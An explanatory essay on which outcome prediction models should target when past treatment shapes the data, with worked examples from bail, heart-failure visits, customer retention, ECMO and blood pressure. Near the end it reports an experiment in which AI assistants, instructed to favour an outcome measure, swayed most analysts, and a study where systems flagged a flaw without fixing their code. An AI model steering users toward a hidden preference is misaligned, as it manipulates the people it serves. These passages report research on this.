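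Suppose a court starts sending everyone reminders of their court dates but still uses a risk score trained before the reminders began. The score gives a woman a 20% risk of missing her date. If reminders cut everyone's risk by 21%, hers is now 15.8%. If the court sets stricter terms for anyone who scores above 18%, it will impose them on her even though her actual risk is below that threshold. The score may have been accurate when it was built, but it estimates her risk without reminders.

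Many US jurisdictions have introduced risk scores as part of bail reforms that also include reminders and other support. The scores were developed using data from defendants who had none of this help. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson (2018) argue that the scores will therefore tend to overstate risk and could undermine the reforms they were meant to serve. They call such estimates "zombie predictions".

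Reforms can also make a score too low. In California, a score trained on arrests within 30 days under the old rules would have predicted an average rate of 14.6%. Under zero bail the rate was about 23%, because people were free on days they would previously have spent in jail. A reform that combines reminders with earlier release could therefore make predictions of missed court dates too high and predictions of new arrests too low.

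A developer's simplest reply is to update the score. If reminders reduce everyone's risk by a fifth, the court can multiply each prediction by 0.8, and the order of defendants stays the same. But reminders are more likely to help people who forget than people who intend to flee. If they cut one defendant's risk from 30% to 15% and another's from 20% to 19%, their order reverses, and the court needs to retrain the model on outcomes recorded since the reminders began.

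Dobbie and Yang argue more broadly that risk scores could reduce detention, pretrial crime and racial disparities together. That depends on judges using the scores. Gupta and colleagues found that judges in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh set very different bail for similar defendants, even though both cities had a risk tool. Dobbie and colleagues note that Philadelphia's judges followed the city's bail guidelines only about half the time. Without an up-to-date score, a judge has to rely on experience, much of which may also predate the reminders.

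## Which outcome a risk score should predict

A court that retrains its score after introducing reminders has to decide what the new score should estimate. It could be a defendant's chance of missing court under current practice, her chance if nobody reminds her, or how much a reminder lowers that chance. The exact quantity that developers want a model to estimate is called its target, or in statistics its estimand, and they often leave it unspecified. Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction under interventions*, notes that matching treatment to a patient's "underlying risk" is ambiguous, because it could mean the risk without any treatment or the risk under current treatment.

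### Four possible targets

For a person with features x, a developer could choose any of these:

risk under current care = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

risk without treatment = P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x)

risk under each option = P(Y(a) = 1 | X = x), for every option a

benefit = P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x) − P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x)

In an invented example, a clinic wants to prevent emergency hospital admissions among 300 patients with heart failure, who fall into three groups of 100. Last year its nurses regularly visited 150 similar patients at home. This year they can visit only 100 of the 300.

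| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share visited last year | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Risk under current care | 44% | 25% | 49% |
| Risk without visits | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Risk with visits | 40% | 10% | 45% |
| Benefit of visits | 20 points | 30 points | 5 points |

If the clinic ranks patients by risk under current care, the nurses will visit group C, and 145 of the 300 patients will need emergency admission. If it ranks them by the risk they would face without visits, the nurses will visit group A, and 130 will need admission. If it ranks them by how much they would benefit from visits, the nurses will visit group B, and 120 will. The totals differ even though all three scores are perfectly accurate, because each estimates something different.

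Risk under current care is the right target for someone who will leave care as it is. A hospital planning its beds can add up the scores and expect 118 admissions, provided the nurses make as many visits as last year and to the same kinds of patient. An insurer also wants to predict what will actually happen. In the slides for *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says the unedited pneumonia model is correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. An insurer choosing which patients to enrol in a care programme would therefore need a different score.

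Doctors can also use this target to tell patients what to expect, as long as nobody has decided on treatment yet. A patient in group A has a 44% risk at that point. After the decision, her risk is 40% if the clinic has promised her visits and 60% if it has refused them.

Risk without treatment helps staff find people whom they can safely leave untreated. A high risk is less useful for deciding whom to treat, because treatment may not reduce it much. For example, half of group C would need emergency admission without visits, but visits would prevent only a tenth of those admissions.

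When a patient and a doctor choose between options, the risk under each one is more useful than the benefit alone. A benefit of 5 percentage points could mean a fall from 50% to 45% or from 6% to 1%, and a patient worried about side effects may feel differently about the two. Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2024) argue in *Risk-Based Decision Making* that showing the risks can serve people better than recommending a decision, because patients and doctors value outcomes differently and may change their minds.

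Predicting benefit suits the clinic because it is trying to prevent as many admissions as possible with a fixed number of visits. If the cost or side effects of a visit varied between patients, the clinic would have to take those into account too.

A model may not estimate every risk needed for the decision it is meant to support. Van Geloven cites a review of 58 studies that predicted deaths among patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 included only patients already on the machine, so their models estimate the risk of death with treatment. That could help a doctor advise the family of someone on ECMO. But the main aim of 11 of the studies was to help decide whether to start ECMO, which also requires an estimate of the risk without it.

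### When a forecast is enough

Some decisions do not require an estimate of what the treatment does. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two people who are thinking about rain. One is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work and needs only a forecast. The other faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether dancing causes rain. If π is the payoff from decision T when the outcome is Y, then

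dπ/dT = ∂π/∂T + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂T)

The first term is the direct value of acting, which can depend on the outcome. For example, an umbrella is useful only in the rain. The second term is the value of changing the outcome. Carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather, so ∂Y/∂T is zero and a good forecast is enough to decide whether to carry one. A rain dance has no direct value, so only the second term remains, and the decision depends on whether the dance works.

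Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to hip and knee replacement. The operation relieves pain, but recovery takes months, so a patient who soon dies of something else goes through the surgery for little or no gain. The doctor needs to predict survival and can ignore the effect of surgery on survival if it is negligible.

The researchers used the records of 98,090 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, who had one of these operations in 2010. In the first month 1.4% died, some possibly from complications of surgery. The researchers excluded those deaths to keep the operation's own effect out of the forecast, and predicted deaths over the next 11 months, when 4.2% died. They give two death rates for the 1% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 56% in the text and 43.5% in a table. The lower rate fits their statement that this group accounted for 10% of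 the futile operations.

They then simulated taking operations from the riskiest 10% of patients and giving them to lower-risk patients who were eligible but had not had surgery. This would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for people who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, nearly four-fifths of those who lost their place. Deciding whether that exchange is worthwhile takes more than an accurate forecast.

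The simulation also depends on how surgeons chose their patients. The model learned only from people who had surgery, but the researchers used it to score the people who would replace them. If surgeons turned some of those people down because they looked frail, and the insurance claims did not record that frailty, the forecast for them would be too optimistic. The assumption that surgery leaves later survival unchanged would also fail if surgery caused late complications or if walking again improved patients' health.

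A forecast that is good enough for deciding whether to operate may not show how to make the operation safer. *Advancing preoperative planning technology in total joint arthroplasty* describes a newer model that predicts death within a year of joint replacement, with an AUC of 0.761. The paper suggests that older patients with signs such as poor kidney function or a low blood count should generally have further preparation before surgery. Whether that preparation would help depends on whether these signs contribute to the deaths. A low blood count may itself raise the risk of death, or it may be a sign of another illness that would remain after doctors corrected the count.

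Kleinberg and colleagues also list bail among their prediction problems, although detention changes whether a defendant comes to court. In this case a forecast is enough because the effect of detention is known in advance. Jailing a defendant until trial removes all risk of a missed court date.

### Greatest risk or greatest benefit

In most treatment decisions the effect is neither zero nor known in advance for each person, and the people at greatest risk may not be the ones who gain most. Let k be the fraction of a group's risk that treatment removes, so that benefit is k · r₀. If group A has a higher risk without treatment than group B, treating A first is still the wrong way to prevent the most events when

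r₀(A) / r₀(B) < k(B) / k(A)

At the clinic, A's risk without visits is 1.5 times B's. Visits remove three-quarters of B's risk but only a third of A's, so the proportional reduction is 2.25 times as large in B. This more than offsets A's higher risk, so sending the nurses to B instead of A prevents 10 more admissions.

Businesses trying to keep customers face the same choice. The usual method is to predict who is most likely to leave and send those people an offer. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) tested this with two field experiments. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Because the companies had compared customers with and without the offer, Ascarza could model who responded to it.

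According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*, choosing which customers get a retention offer by their predicted response to it, instead of their risk of leaving, lowered the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, offers to the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave. An offer may remind people of a subscription they had meant to cancel, though the experiments would detect the harm whatever its cause.

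Targeting by risk sometimes works. In a randomised trial at another telephone company, *Target the Ego or Target the Group* found that putting customers who were likely to leave on a list for a phone call cut the share who left by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2%. That effect is worthwhile, but it does not show whether the same number of calls would have kept more customers if the company had chosen them by their expected response to a call.

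The medical evidence for targeting by benefit includes a reanalysis of two trials by Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023), in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach*. The trials had randomly assigned 10,672 people to a systolic blood pressure target below 120 or below 140. Inoue and his co-authors used a causal forest, a method that repeatedly splits the participants into subgroups and looks for splits where the effect of treatment differs. Then they compared two rules for choosing who should get the lower target:

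| | Pressure of 130 or more | Estimated benefit above zero |
|---|---|---|
| People treated | 7,943 | 8,563 |
| Fall in cardiovascular events over three years | 1.65 points | 9.36 points |
| People treated to prevent one event | 61 | 11 |

Two further rules, based on ten-year risk scores instead of blood pressure, also produced falls of only about 2 points.

The advantage of the benefit rule looks too large to be real. Across both trials, 9.3% of people with the higher blood pressure target had an event, compared with 7.7% of those with the lower one, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. If the lower target reduced the risk of 8,563 people by an average of 9.36 points, it must have raised the risk of the other 2,109 by about 30 points for the overall reduction to be only 1.6. That much harm is hard to believe when fewer than one in ten participants had an event. The study's calibration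 check also suggests that the advantage is overstated, since actual differences in benefit between people were only about half as large as predicted. The trials may well include people who benefit more than their blood pressure would lead us to expect, but the fivefold advantage should not guide treatment until other data confirm it, and Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa also call for validation.

*The High-benefit Approach*, a later review (Inoue, 2025), extends the argument to genetic risk. In British and Japanese data, the extra disease risk associated with obesity or smoking was mostly no greater in people at high genetic risk than in others, and was sometimes smaller. Inoue infers that people at high genetic risk will not necessarily benefit most from losing weight or quitting smoking. However, the data show how risk differs between people, not what happens when someone makes these changes.

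### School dropout in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave schools a dropout risk score for every student in grades 6 to 9, based on more than 40 features. The state's education department said the scores could lead to interventions that prevent dropout. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the department gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did. Because those records are missing, nobody can work out which students would have stayed in school without help, or which ones a tutor or counsellor helped most.

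*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of data. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that because Wisconsin is highly segregated, data about whole schools or districts predict dropout as reliably as data about individual students. He also thought school or district predictions were more useful, and The Markup suggests they might help direct state spending or staff training to whole schools.

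In the 2025 version of their paper, Perdomo and colleagues say their argument holds even if individual predictions are very accurate and effective help exists. The argument is strongest where inequality between places drives the outcome. If most students at one school are at high risk, identifying those at highest risk adds little to knowing which school they attend. The argument would not apply to pneumonia, because patients in the same ward can have very different risks.

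### The case for choosing by risk

Risk is often a good guide to benefit. If a drug removes a quarter of everyone's risk, someone with a 40% risk gains 10 percentage points and someone with an 8% risk gains 2, so ranking people by risk or by benefit gives the same order. For the order to reverse, the drug would have to remove more than five times as large a fraction of the second person's risk as of the first's. Fivefold differences in risk are common in medicine, but drugs whose relative effect varies that much are much harder to find.

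Research on blood pressure treatment supports this. Karmali, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Blood pressure-lowering treatment strategies based on cardiovascular risk versus blood pressure*, pooled individual data from trials and concluded that predicted cardiovascular risk should help guide treatment, at least for people at moderate to high risk. A modelling study listed by Stanford Health Care compared two strategies for China and India. Treating adults with a ten-year risk of 10% or more cost about the same as treating people to a target blood pressure, and saved about 5 million more years of healthy life in each country. Doctors using the first strategy would choose patients by their risk, but the study calls it "benefit-based" because it assumes that people at higher risk have more to gain.

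These studies compared risk with blood pressure, not with an individual estimate of benefit. They also support choosing patients by their risk without treatment. If past treatment has made the people who benefit most appear low-risk, a score that predicts risk under current care can rank them last.

Benefit is also harder to estimate than risk. Suppose a trial follows 1,000 untreated people, of whom 10% have a heart attack, and 1,000 treated people, of whom 7.5% do. The untreated risk of 10% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. The benefit of 2.5 points has a margin of about 2.5 points, so the true benefit could be close to zero or close to 5 points. Estimates of how the benefit differs between groups within the trial, such as old and young people, are even less precise. A developer may therefore do better with a reliable estimate of risk and one average treatment effect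 than with a very uncertain effect for each person.

A third argument is about fairness. Many people think that those in the greatest need should come first, even if others would gain more. On that principle, the clinic could visit group A, whose patients are in the most danger without visits, and accept 10 more admissions overall. But the principle does not justify visiting group C, whose patients would gain very little and have the highest risk under current care partly because nurses rarely visited them. Inoue argues that people with high risk and low benefit need a different treatment, and that giving them one that works only on average can widen health inequalities.

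Choosing by benefit can also favour disadvantaged people. Inoue describes a reanalysis of an experiment in Oregon that gave low-income adults public health insurance. On average the insurance did not significantly lower blood pressure, but it did in a subgroup of people who had previously spent little or nothing on health care. A score that used past spending as a sign of need would have ranked those people near the bottom.

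Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object more broadly to basing decisions about people on machine-learning predictions of their futures. They argue that such systems share flaws that are hard to fix with better technology and that cancel out the promised gains in accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They consider such a system illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws. A shorter account of the paper, *AI cannot predict the future*, describes 27 questions that campaigners can use to challenge a system and developers can use to check their own.

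A better target alone would not satisfy this objection, because a benefit score is still a prediction about an individual. But the clinic has to distribute its 100 visits somehow, and nurses who choose patients by experience are also making predictions, without writing them down. A developer who has measured what the visits achieve, and for whom, can at least compare the score with the nurses' choices. The Wisconsin system's developers could not have done this, because nobody recorded what the schools did.

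### What "without treatment" means

People can mean several things by Y(0). For the man with pneumonia, going without hospital treatment still meant taking antibiotics at home. A researcher who took Y(0) to mean no medicine at all would get a much higher risk and would exaggerate the benefit of admission. Y(0) is harder to define when the doctor can change her mind later.

Luijken and colleagues explain this with women who have high-risk pregnancies and are in hospital to give birth. At the start of labour, the woman and her doctors can choose a caesarean or continue with a vaginal birth. The outcome is serious harm to mother or baby within 72 hours, meaning death or a need for intensive care. If they decide against a caesarean now, the risk they want to know depends on what happens next. Luijken and colleagues distinguish three possibilities:

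- no caesarean at any point in the labour;
- no caesarean for the next hour, and after that whatever doctors in the training data usually did;
- a caesarean as soon as the baby's heart rate becomes abnormal, and only then.

Suppose 1,000 women have the same readings at the start of labour (all numbers here are invented). An immediate caesarean would lead to serious harm in 3% of cases. If labour continues, the baby's heart rate will become abnormal in 200 of them. Harm then follows in 30% of those 200 cases if doctors don't operate and in 5% if they do. Among the other 800, harm follows in 1%. Doctors at hospital 1 usually operate on 60% of the women whose babies have an abnormal heart rate, and doctors at hospital 2 on 90%.

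| Plan at the start of labour | Cases of serious harm per 1,000 women |
|---|---|
| Caesarean at once | 30 |
| No caesarean at any point | 68 |
| Wait, then usual care at hospital 1 | 38 |
| Wait, then usual care at hospital 2 | 23 |
| Wait, and operate if the heart rate is abnormal | 18 |

A model that assumes no caesarean at any point predicts the risk of a plan that no one would follow, because nobody intends to refuse surgery to a woman whose baby is in distress. The resulting figure of 68 makes immediate surgery look much safer than waiting. This risk may also be impossible to estimate, because overlap fails if doctors always operate in the worst cases.

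Waiting and then following usual care is closer to the real decision, but the estimate again depends on past practice. Waiting is more dangerous than immediate surgery at hospital 1 and safer at hospital 2, although the women are identical. Luijken and colleagues warn that such predictions apply only where doctors make later decisions in a similar way. Replacing usual care with a fixed rule about heart rate removes this dependence, so the estimate of 18 holds at any hospital where surgery is equally good and doctors follow the rule.

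If staff recalculate the risk every hour, they can use the latest readings and leave out women who have already given birth. They could also predict only harm in the next hour, which fits the time until the next decision, but an hour's delay can cause harm that appears much later. For short forecasts, Luijken and colleagues suggest predicting an earlier warning sign instead, such as a lack of oxygen in the baby.

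Long-term drugs raise the same difficulty. Van Geloven asks what it means to predict the five-year risk of a patient who "decides not to use" blood pressure drugs, since he could start them tomorrow. She considers it more informative to predict his risk if he takes none for the whole five years. Statin scores need a similar definition. But the five-year risk without drugs overstates the danger of waiting until his next appointment, when he may decide to start them.

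To avoid such ambiguities, Luijken and colleagues recommend that developers define a target by stating:

- which people the model is for, and in what setting;
- when staff will use it;
- which treatment options it covers, and how long each lasts;
- which outcome it predicts, and over what period;
- which measurements staff will have at that moment.

### Reporting guidelines and models of whole health records

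The main guidelines for prediction models assume that doctors will use the models to choose treatments. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting such models, says that "their primary use is to support clinical decision making" and gives starting treatment as an example (quoted in Van Geloven). PROBAST, a 2019 tool for judging the risk of bias in prediction studies, also mentions decisions about therapy.

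TRIPOD+AI also asks developers to describe, where relevant, any treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them. This helps readers judge how much treatment may have masked patients' untreated risk. But a developer could report that 40% of patients took a statin and that the model did not account for this, and still not tell doctors that the score is unsuitable for deciding who should start a statin. Stating what treatment the predicted risk assumes would make that clear.

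The omission matters more for generative models of health records, such as Delphi-2M, which forecast many diseases at once. These models learn to predict the next entries in a person's medical history from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. Unless the developers correct for treatment, the models predict risk under current care for every disease, and treatment masks a different amount of the underlying risk in each.

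A user might try to get around this by adding a prescription to a patient's record and asking the model to continue the record. The model would then predict what happens to people whose doctors prescribed the drug, so an effective drug could appear to raise the risk of the disease it prevents, as blood pressure drugs did in the ordinary model of Jane's heart risk.

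## Three ways of handling past treatment in the training data

Developers who want to predict risk without treatment usually have to use records in which many people received it. Van Geloven and colleagues examine three common ways of handling this: ignoring the treatment, adding it to the model as a predictor, and training only on people who did not receive it (or only on people who did). All three are easy to program, and a doctor could mistake any of their results for the risk without treatment.

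### Ignoring the treatment

A developer who leaves treatment out of the model gets the risk under current care, r₀(x) − p(x) · b(x). This equals the risk without treatment only if nobody with those features received the treatment, or if the treatment made no difference on average to people with those features. QRISK3 handles later statin use this way.

Readers often cannot tell whether a developer has done this. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* covered 302 articles on heart disease and stroke models, and 91 of them gave no information about relevant treatments. The share that gave some information rose from 56% among articles published up to 2008 to 83% among those published between 2009 and mid-2013.

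A variant is to count the treatment itself as a bad outcome. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, give the example of a pre-eclampsia model whose list of severe outcomes included needing a blood transfusion, a breathing tube or dialysis. A woman whom doctors rescued then no longer looks healthy in the data. But the prediction now depends on how readily doctors use these treatments. At a hospital that gives more transfusions than the training hospitals did, more women will have a "severe outcome" than the model predicts. Doctors also cannot use the score to decide whether to start one of the listed treatments, because it partly predicts that decision.

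### Adding treatment as a predictor

The model can instead include a term for treatment:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β · X + θT

Here p is the predicted chance of the outcome and θ is the difference treatment makes to the log odds in the records. To get a risk without treatment, the doctor enters "no", which sets T to 0. The model then estimates P(Y = 1 | X = x, T = 0), the recorded risk among similar people who went untreated.

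The PREDICT equations, developed from the records of more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand, estimate the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and include such a term for blood pressure drugs. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes blood pressure drugs and has a systolic pressure of 120. Her predicted risk was 15%. When they changed only the answer about the drugs to "no", it fell to 11%.

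Neither pair of figures is a reason for her to stop taking the drugs. The likely explanation is confounding, in which another factor affects both who gets the treatment and who has the outcome. Doctors prescribe these drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, and that history also raises the risk of heart disease. PREDICT has no term for an earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure, so the drug term includes some of the effect of that history.

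Her blood pressure reading may cause another error. If she was taking the drugs when a nurse measured 120, the reading partly reflects the treatment. Entering "no" compares her with women whose pressure is 120 without drugs, but hers would probably rise if she stopped taking them.

Statisticians call including a variable that the treatment can change "conditioning on a consequence of treatment". Van Geloven and colleagues illustrate it with a study of Covid-19 deaths among more than 17 million adults in the UK, in which current smokers appeared to have a lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so it compared smokers and non-smokers with similar respiratory health and left out some of the harm smoking does. The researchers had warned against reading their results as cause and effect, but policymakers in France nearly left smokers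 out of measures to protect vulnerable people.

Including respiratory disease can also create a false association. Suppose an inherited condition causes lung disease and makes Covid-19 more dangerous. Smoking can also cause lung disease, so among people who have it, non-smokers are more likely than smokers to have the inherited condition. Smokers in this group could then appear to be at lower risk even if smoking had no effect on deaths from Covid-19.

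The same kind of error can arise from how researchers choose whom to study. Some models built only from heart patients predict fewer deaths among those with obesity. This could happen, for example, in a hypothetical population of 1,000 people with obesity and 1,000 without. In each group, 50 people have an inherited disorder that always leads to heart disease. Another 150 people with obesity and 50 without obesity develop heart disease for other reasons. Among heart patients, the death rate is 40% for those with the disorder and 10% for the rest, whatever their weight.

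| | With obesity | Without obesity |
|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | 200 | 100 |
| Share with the inherited disorder | 25% | 50% |
| Deaths | 35 | 25 |
| Death rate among heart patients | 17.5% | 25% |

Obesity led to 10 extra deaths, but because of selection bias, a model trained only on the heart patients would predict a lower risk for people with obesity. Gaining weight would not help any of these patients, because it would not remove the inherited disorder.

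Entering "no" for treatment gives the risk without treatment only if the other predictors account for all confounding, none of them is a consequence of the treatment, and the way people were selected for the study has not created a false association. Developers usually choose predictors for accuracy instead, and a measurement affected by past treatment may predict very well.

A model with a single treatment term can also give wrong estimates even without any of these problems. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 patients, treatment cut the risk from 30% to 5% in group A and from 12% to 8% in group B. Logistic regression with one treatment term applies the same change in log odds to both groups. When fitted to those records, it estimates A's risk without treatment at about 21% instead of 30%. The developer can fix this by letting the effect of treatment differ between the groups.

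### Training on only one treatment group

Training only on untreated people avoids that difficulty because the model doesn't need to include the effect of treatment, but it leaves a smaller dataset. If doctors treated 80 of every 100 patients, only 20 remain. In the same review of heart disease and stroke models, 20 of the 124 studies that developed a model excluded people who were receiving treatment.

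The quantity is still P(Y = 1 | X = x, T = 0), so confounding affects it just as much. Van Geloven and colleagues expect that a version of PREDICT trained only on people who were not taking blood pressure drugs would again give the woman a risk of about 11%. Most of the people that figure is based on would never have been diagnosed with hypertension.

Other developers train only on people who received the treatment. The resulting model estimates P(Y = 1 | X = x, T = 1), a risk that may not apply to a patient whose treatment is still undecided. For example, Pladet, Barten and colleagues (2023), in *Prognostic models for mortality risk in patients requiring ECMO*, reviewed 58 models for patients on ECMO, the heart-lung machine discussed earlier. They warned against using the models to choose patients for ECMO, as 11 of the articles had intended, because everyone in the data was already on the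 machine.

The mismatch is easy to miss because about two-thirds of the models used measurements taken before ECMO began, so a doctor could enter the same measurements for a patient who is not on ECMO and get a plausible answer. But the data included only patients whom doctors had considered worth treating with ECMO. If doctors turned other patients down because they were too frail, and the data did not record frailty, the model would underestimate those patients' risk.

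Pladet, Luijken and colleagues (2023) write in a second review, *Clinical decision support for ExtraCorporeal Membrane Oxygenation*, that choosing the patients who would benefit most requires data that include people who never received ECMO. They also argue that the risk of death without ECMO is not always informative, because doctors often use it as a last resort. In those cases, they think a model of the risk under current practice could help with the decision, provided its users know how doctors have been choosing patients.

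Suppose doctors put 20 of 100 similar patients on ECMO, and 10 of them survive. The other 80 patients all die. The risk of death under current practice is 90%, but if the 20 were typical of the 100, the risk with ECMO is 50%. A doctor deciding whether to put the next such patient on ECMO needs the second figure, because the first might persuade them that the patient is beyond help.

### When both methods give the right answer

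Adding treatment as a predictor and training only on untreated people can both give the correct risk without treatment. To see when, split that risk into a part for people who received the treatment and a part for people who did not:

P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x) = p(x) · P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x, T = 1) + (1 − p(x)) · P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x, T = 0)

The first probability on the right is unknown, because it describes what would have happened to treated people without treatment. If there is no unmeasured confounding, it equals the second probability, since treated and untreated people with the same recorded features would have had the same risk without treatment. The weights p(x) and 1 − p(x) add up to 1, so the risk without treatment reduces to P(Y = 1 | X = x, T = 0), the recorded risk among untreated people with features x.

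With overlap, the data include untreated people with each set of characteristics. A model trained only on untreated people estimates their recorded risk, and so does a model trained on everyone when a user enters "no" for treatment, as long as the formula is flexible enough. In the same way, training only on treated people or entering "yes" gives the recorded risk with treatment.

A randomised trial satisfies the first condition by design. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore call trials the only setting in which ordinary prediction methods may be enough. But many trials are too small to support individual predictions, and their entry rules exclude many of the people a model is meant for. If participants stop taking the drug, a trial does not directly measure the risk for someone who takes it throughout.

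### When doctors acted on something unrecorded

Outside trials, doctors often have reasons for treatment that do not appear in the data. Suppose 1,000 women have the same recorded features, but 300 of them have a history of severe hypertension that the dataset leaves out. Without drugs, 30% of those 300 would have a heart attack or stroke, compared with 10% of the other 700. The drugs cut everyone's risk by a quarter. Doctors know each woman's history and mostly treat the 300 with a history of severe hypertension.

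| | Past hypertension | No past hypertension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women taking the drugs | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Heart attacks and strokes among them | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Women not taking the drugs | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Heart attacks and strokes among them | 18 | 54 | 72 |

If none of the women took the drugs, 160 would have a heart attack or stroke, a risk of 16%. If all of them took the drugs, the risk would be 12%. The developer sees only the column of totals. A model with treatment as a predictor learns a risk of 16.5% with the drugs and 12% without them, nearly the reverse of the true risks. A model trained only on untreated women also gives a risk of 12% without the drugs.

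Ignoring the drugs gives 13.8% (138 events among 1,000 women), which is also too low but closer to 16%. The same thing happens whenever a treatment helps the people who take it but they still have more recorded events than untreated people with the same features. The overall rate is then higher than the rate among untreated people, and the true risk without treatment is higher still because the treatment prevented some events. PREDICT gives the 75-year-old woman a higher risk on the drugs than off them, so ignoring the drugs would probably have come closer to her untreated risk than entering "no".

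The developer could not detect the problem from the totals alone, because the totals would be the same if all 1,000 women had the same history and the drugs raised their risk from 12% to 16.5%.

The problem is easier to solve if the training data include past hypertension, even if doctors will not have that information when they use the score. The developer can estimate the risk without drugs separately for women with the history (30%) and without it (10%), then average the two, weighted by the share of women in each group, to get 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose the variables that correct for confounding separately from the predictors that doctors will enter.

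### Borrowing the treatment effect from a trial

If a developer cannot estimate a drug's effect from the records, they can take it from a trial. The model keeps the same formula, but the developer fixes θ at the trial's value and estimates only the other terms from the records. In the records of 4 million people, this approach reversed the misleading result for Jane, the imaginary patient whose predicted heart risk had been higher with blood pressure drugs than without them. Editing the asthma term in the pneumonia model was a similar step, but it relied on medical judgement instead of a trial.

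In the example of the 1,000 women, suppose trials have shown that the drugs cut risk by a quarter. If r is the risk without them, the model predicts 600r events among the untreated women and 400 × 0.75r among the treated. Setting the total equal to the 138 recorded events gives r = 138 / 900, or 15.3%. The risk with the drugs is a quarter lower, at 11.5%.

Both figures are much closer to the true 16% and 12%, but still slightly low. The model assumes that treated and untreated women would have had the same risk without the drugs, when the treated women's risk would have been 22% and the untreated women's 12%. The trial result corrects the estimated effect of the drugs, but confounding can still distort the estimated risk without them. Sperrin and colleagues therefore list the absence of unmeasured confounding as one of the conditions for this method.

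This example has a simple remedy. If the drugs cut the treated women's risk by a quarter, their 66 events would have been 66 / 0.75 = 88 without treatment. Adding the 72 events among untreated women gives 160, the correct total. The calculation requires the trial result to hold for the women whom doctors chose to treat, but it does not require the two groups to have had the same starting risk.

Sperrin and colleagues require the trial's effect to apply to the people the model is for. Trial participants who are younger or take their tablets more reliably may benefit more or less than ordinary patients. The trial result must also be adjusted for the same predictors as the risk model because, even in a perfect trial, odds ratios and hazard ratios can change when a model includes more predictors.

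Suppose a drug halves everyone's odds of a stroke. In a trial of the drug, half the participants would have a 10% risk without it, and the other half a 50% risk. The drug lowers these risks to 5.3% and 33.3%. Across the whole trial, the risk falls from 30% to 19.3%, which is an odds ratio of 0.56. A developer who puts 0.56 into a model that already separates low-risk from high-risk patients will understate the benefit, because the correct odds ratio for every patient is 0.5.

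Published trials often report only the overall figure, and Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias many of the effects they used. They also entered each effect as an exact number, so the predictions do not reflect the trials' margins of error. They recommend fixing the treatment effect when there are only a few treatments with known effects and each patient needs just one assessment. At repeat visits, this method can count the benefit of blood pressure drugs twice.

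### AI systems that write prediction code

Analysts increasingly ask AI systems to write the code for their models, which can leave the choice of target to the system. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure their AI assistant had instructions to favour.

In their own study, published in November 2026, Zhang and Coston tested 11 systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the five described earlier. They collected 9,240 responses about child welfare, healthcare and job training. Each request described the data, included ten sample rows and asked for code. In all three settings, the right target was the expected outcome without the investigation, care programme or training.

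The requests came in seven versions. One gave no hint about past decisions. Three described in ordinary language how the decision affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, with increasing detail about the target. The other three gave the target and the assumption of no unmeasured confounding in mathematical notation, told the system to train only on untreated cases, or did both.

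The table shows how often the code suited the target, first without a hint and then with the shortest plain description, which never stated the target outright. The researchers tested six systems in August 2026 and five newer ones in September.

| | Six earlier systems, no hint | Five newer systems, no hint | Six earlier systems, decision described | Five newer systems, decision described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
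| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Job training | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

When the request included the target, the assumption and the method, both sets of systems produced suitable code in 99% to 100% of responses. Without a hint, the systems did better on the job training data. Zhang and Coston suspect this is because those data are famous in research on cause and effect, so the systems' training material may have covered the problem.

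The systems had enough information to identify the problem with the child-welfare request, and the newer ones often did. According to the request, the model would inform screening decisions, and according to the data description, investigated families were referred for services. One defence of the systems is that the request was for a model of re-referral, and a model of recorded re-referrals is literally that.

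The systems often mentioned the problem but did not fix it in their code. When given no hint, the newer systems did this in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of job-training responses. GPT-6 Astra mentioned the problem in 28 of 30 child-welfare responses and fixed it in none. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in all 30 and fixed it in 24.

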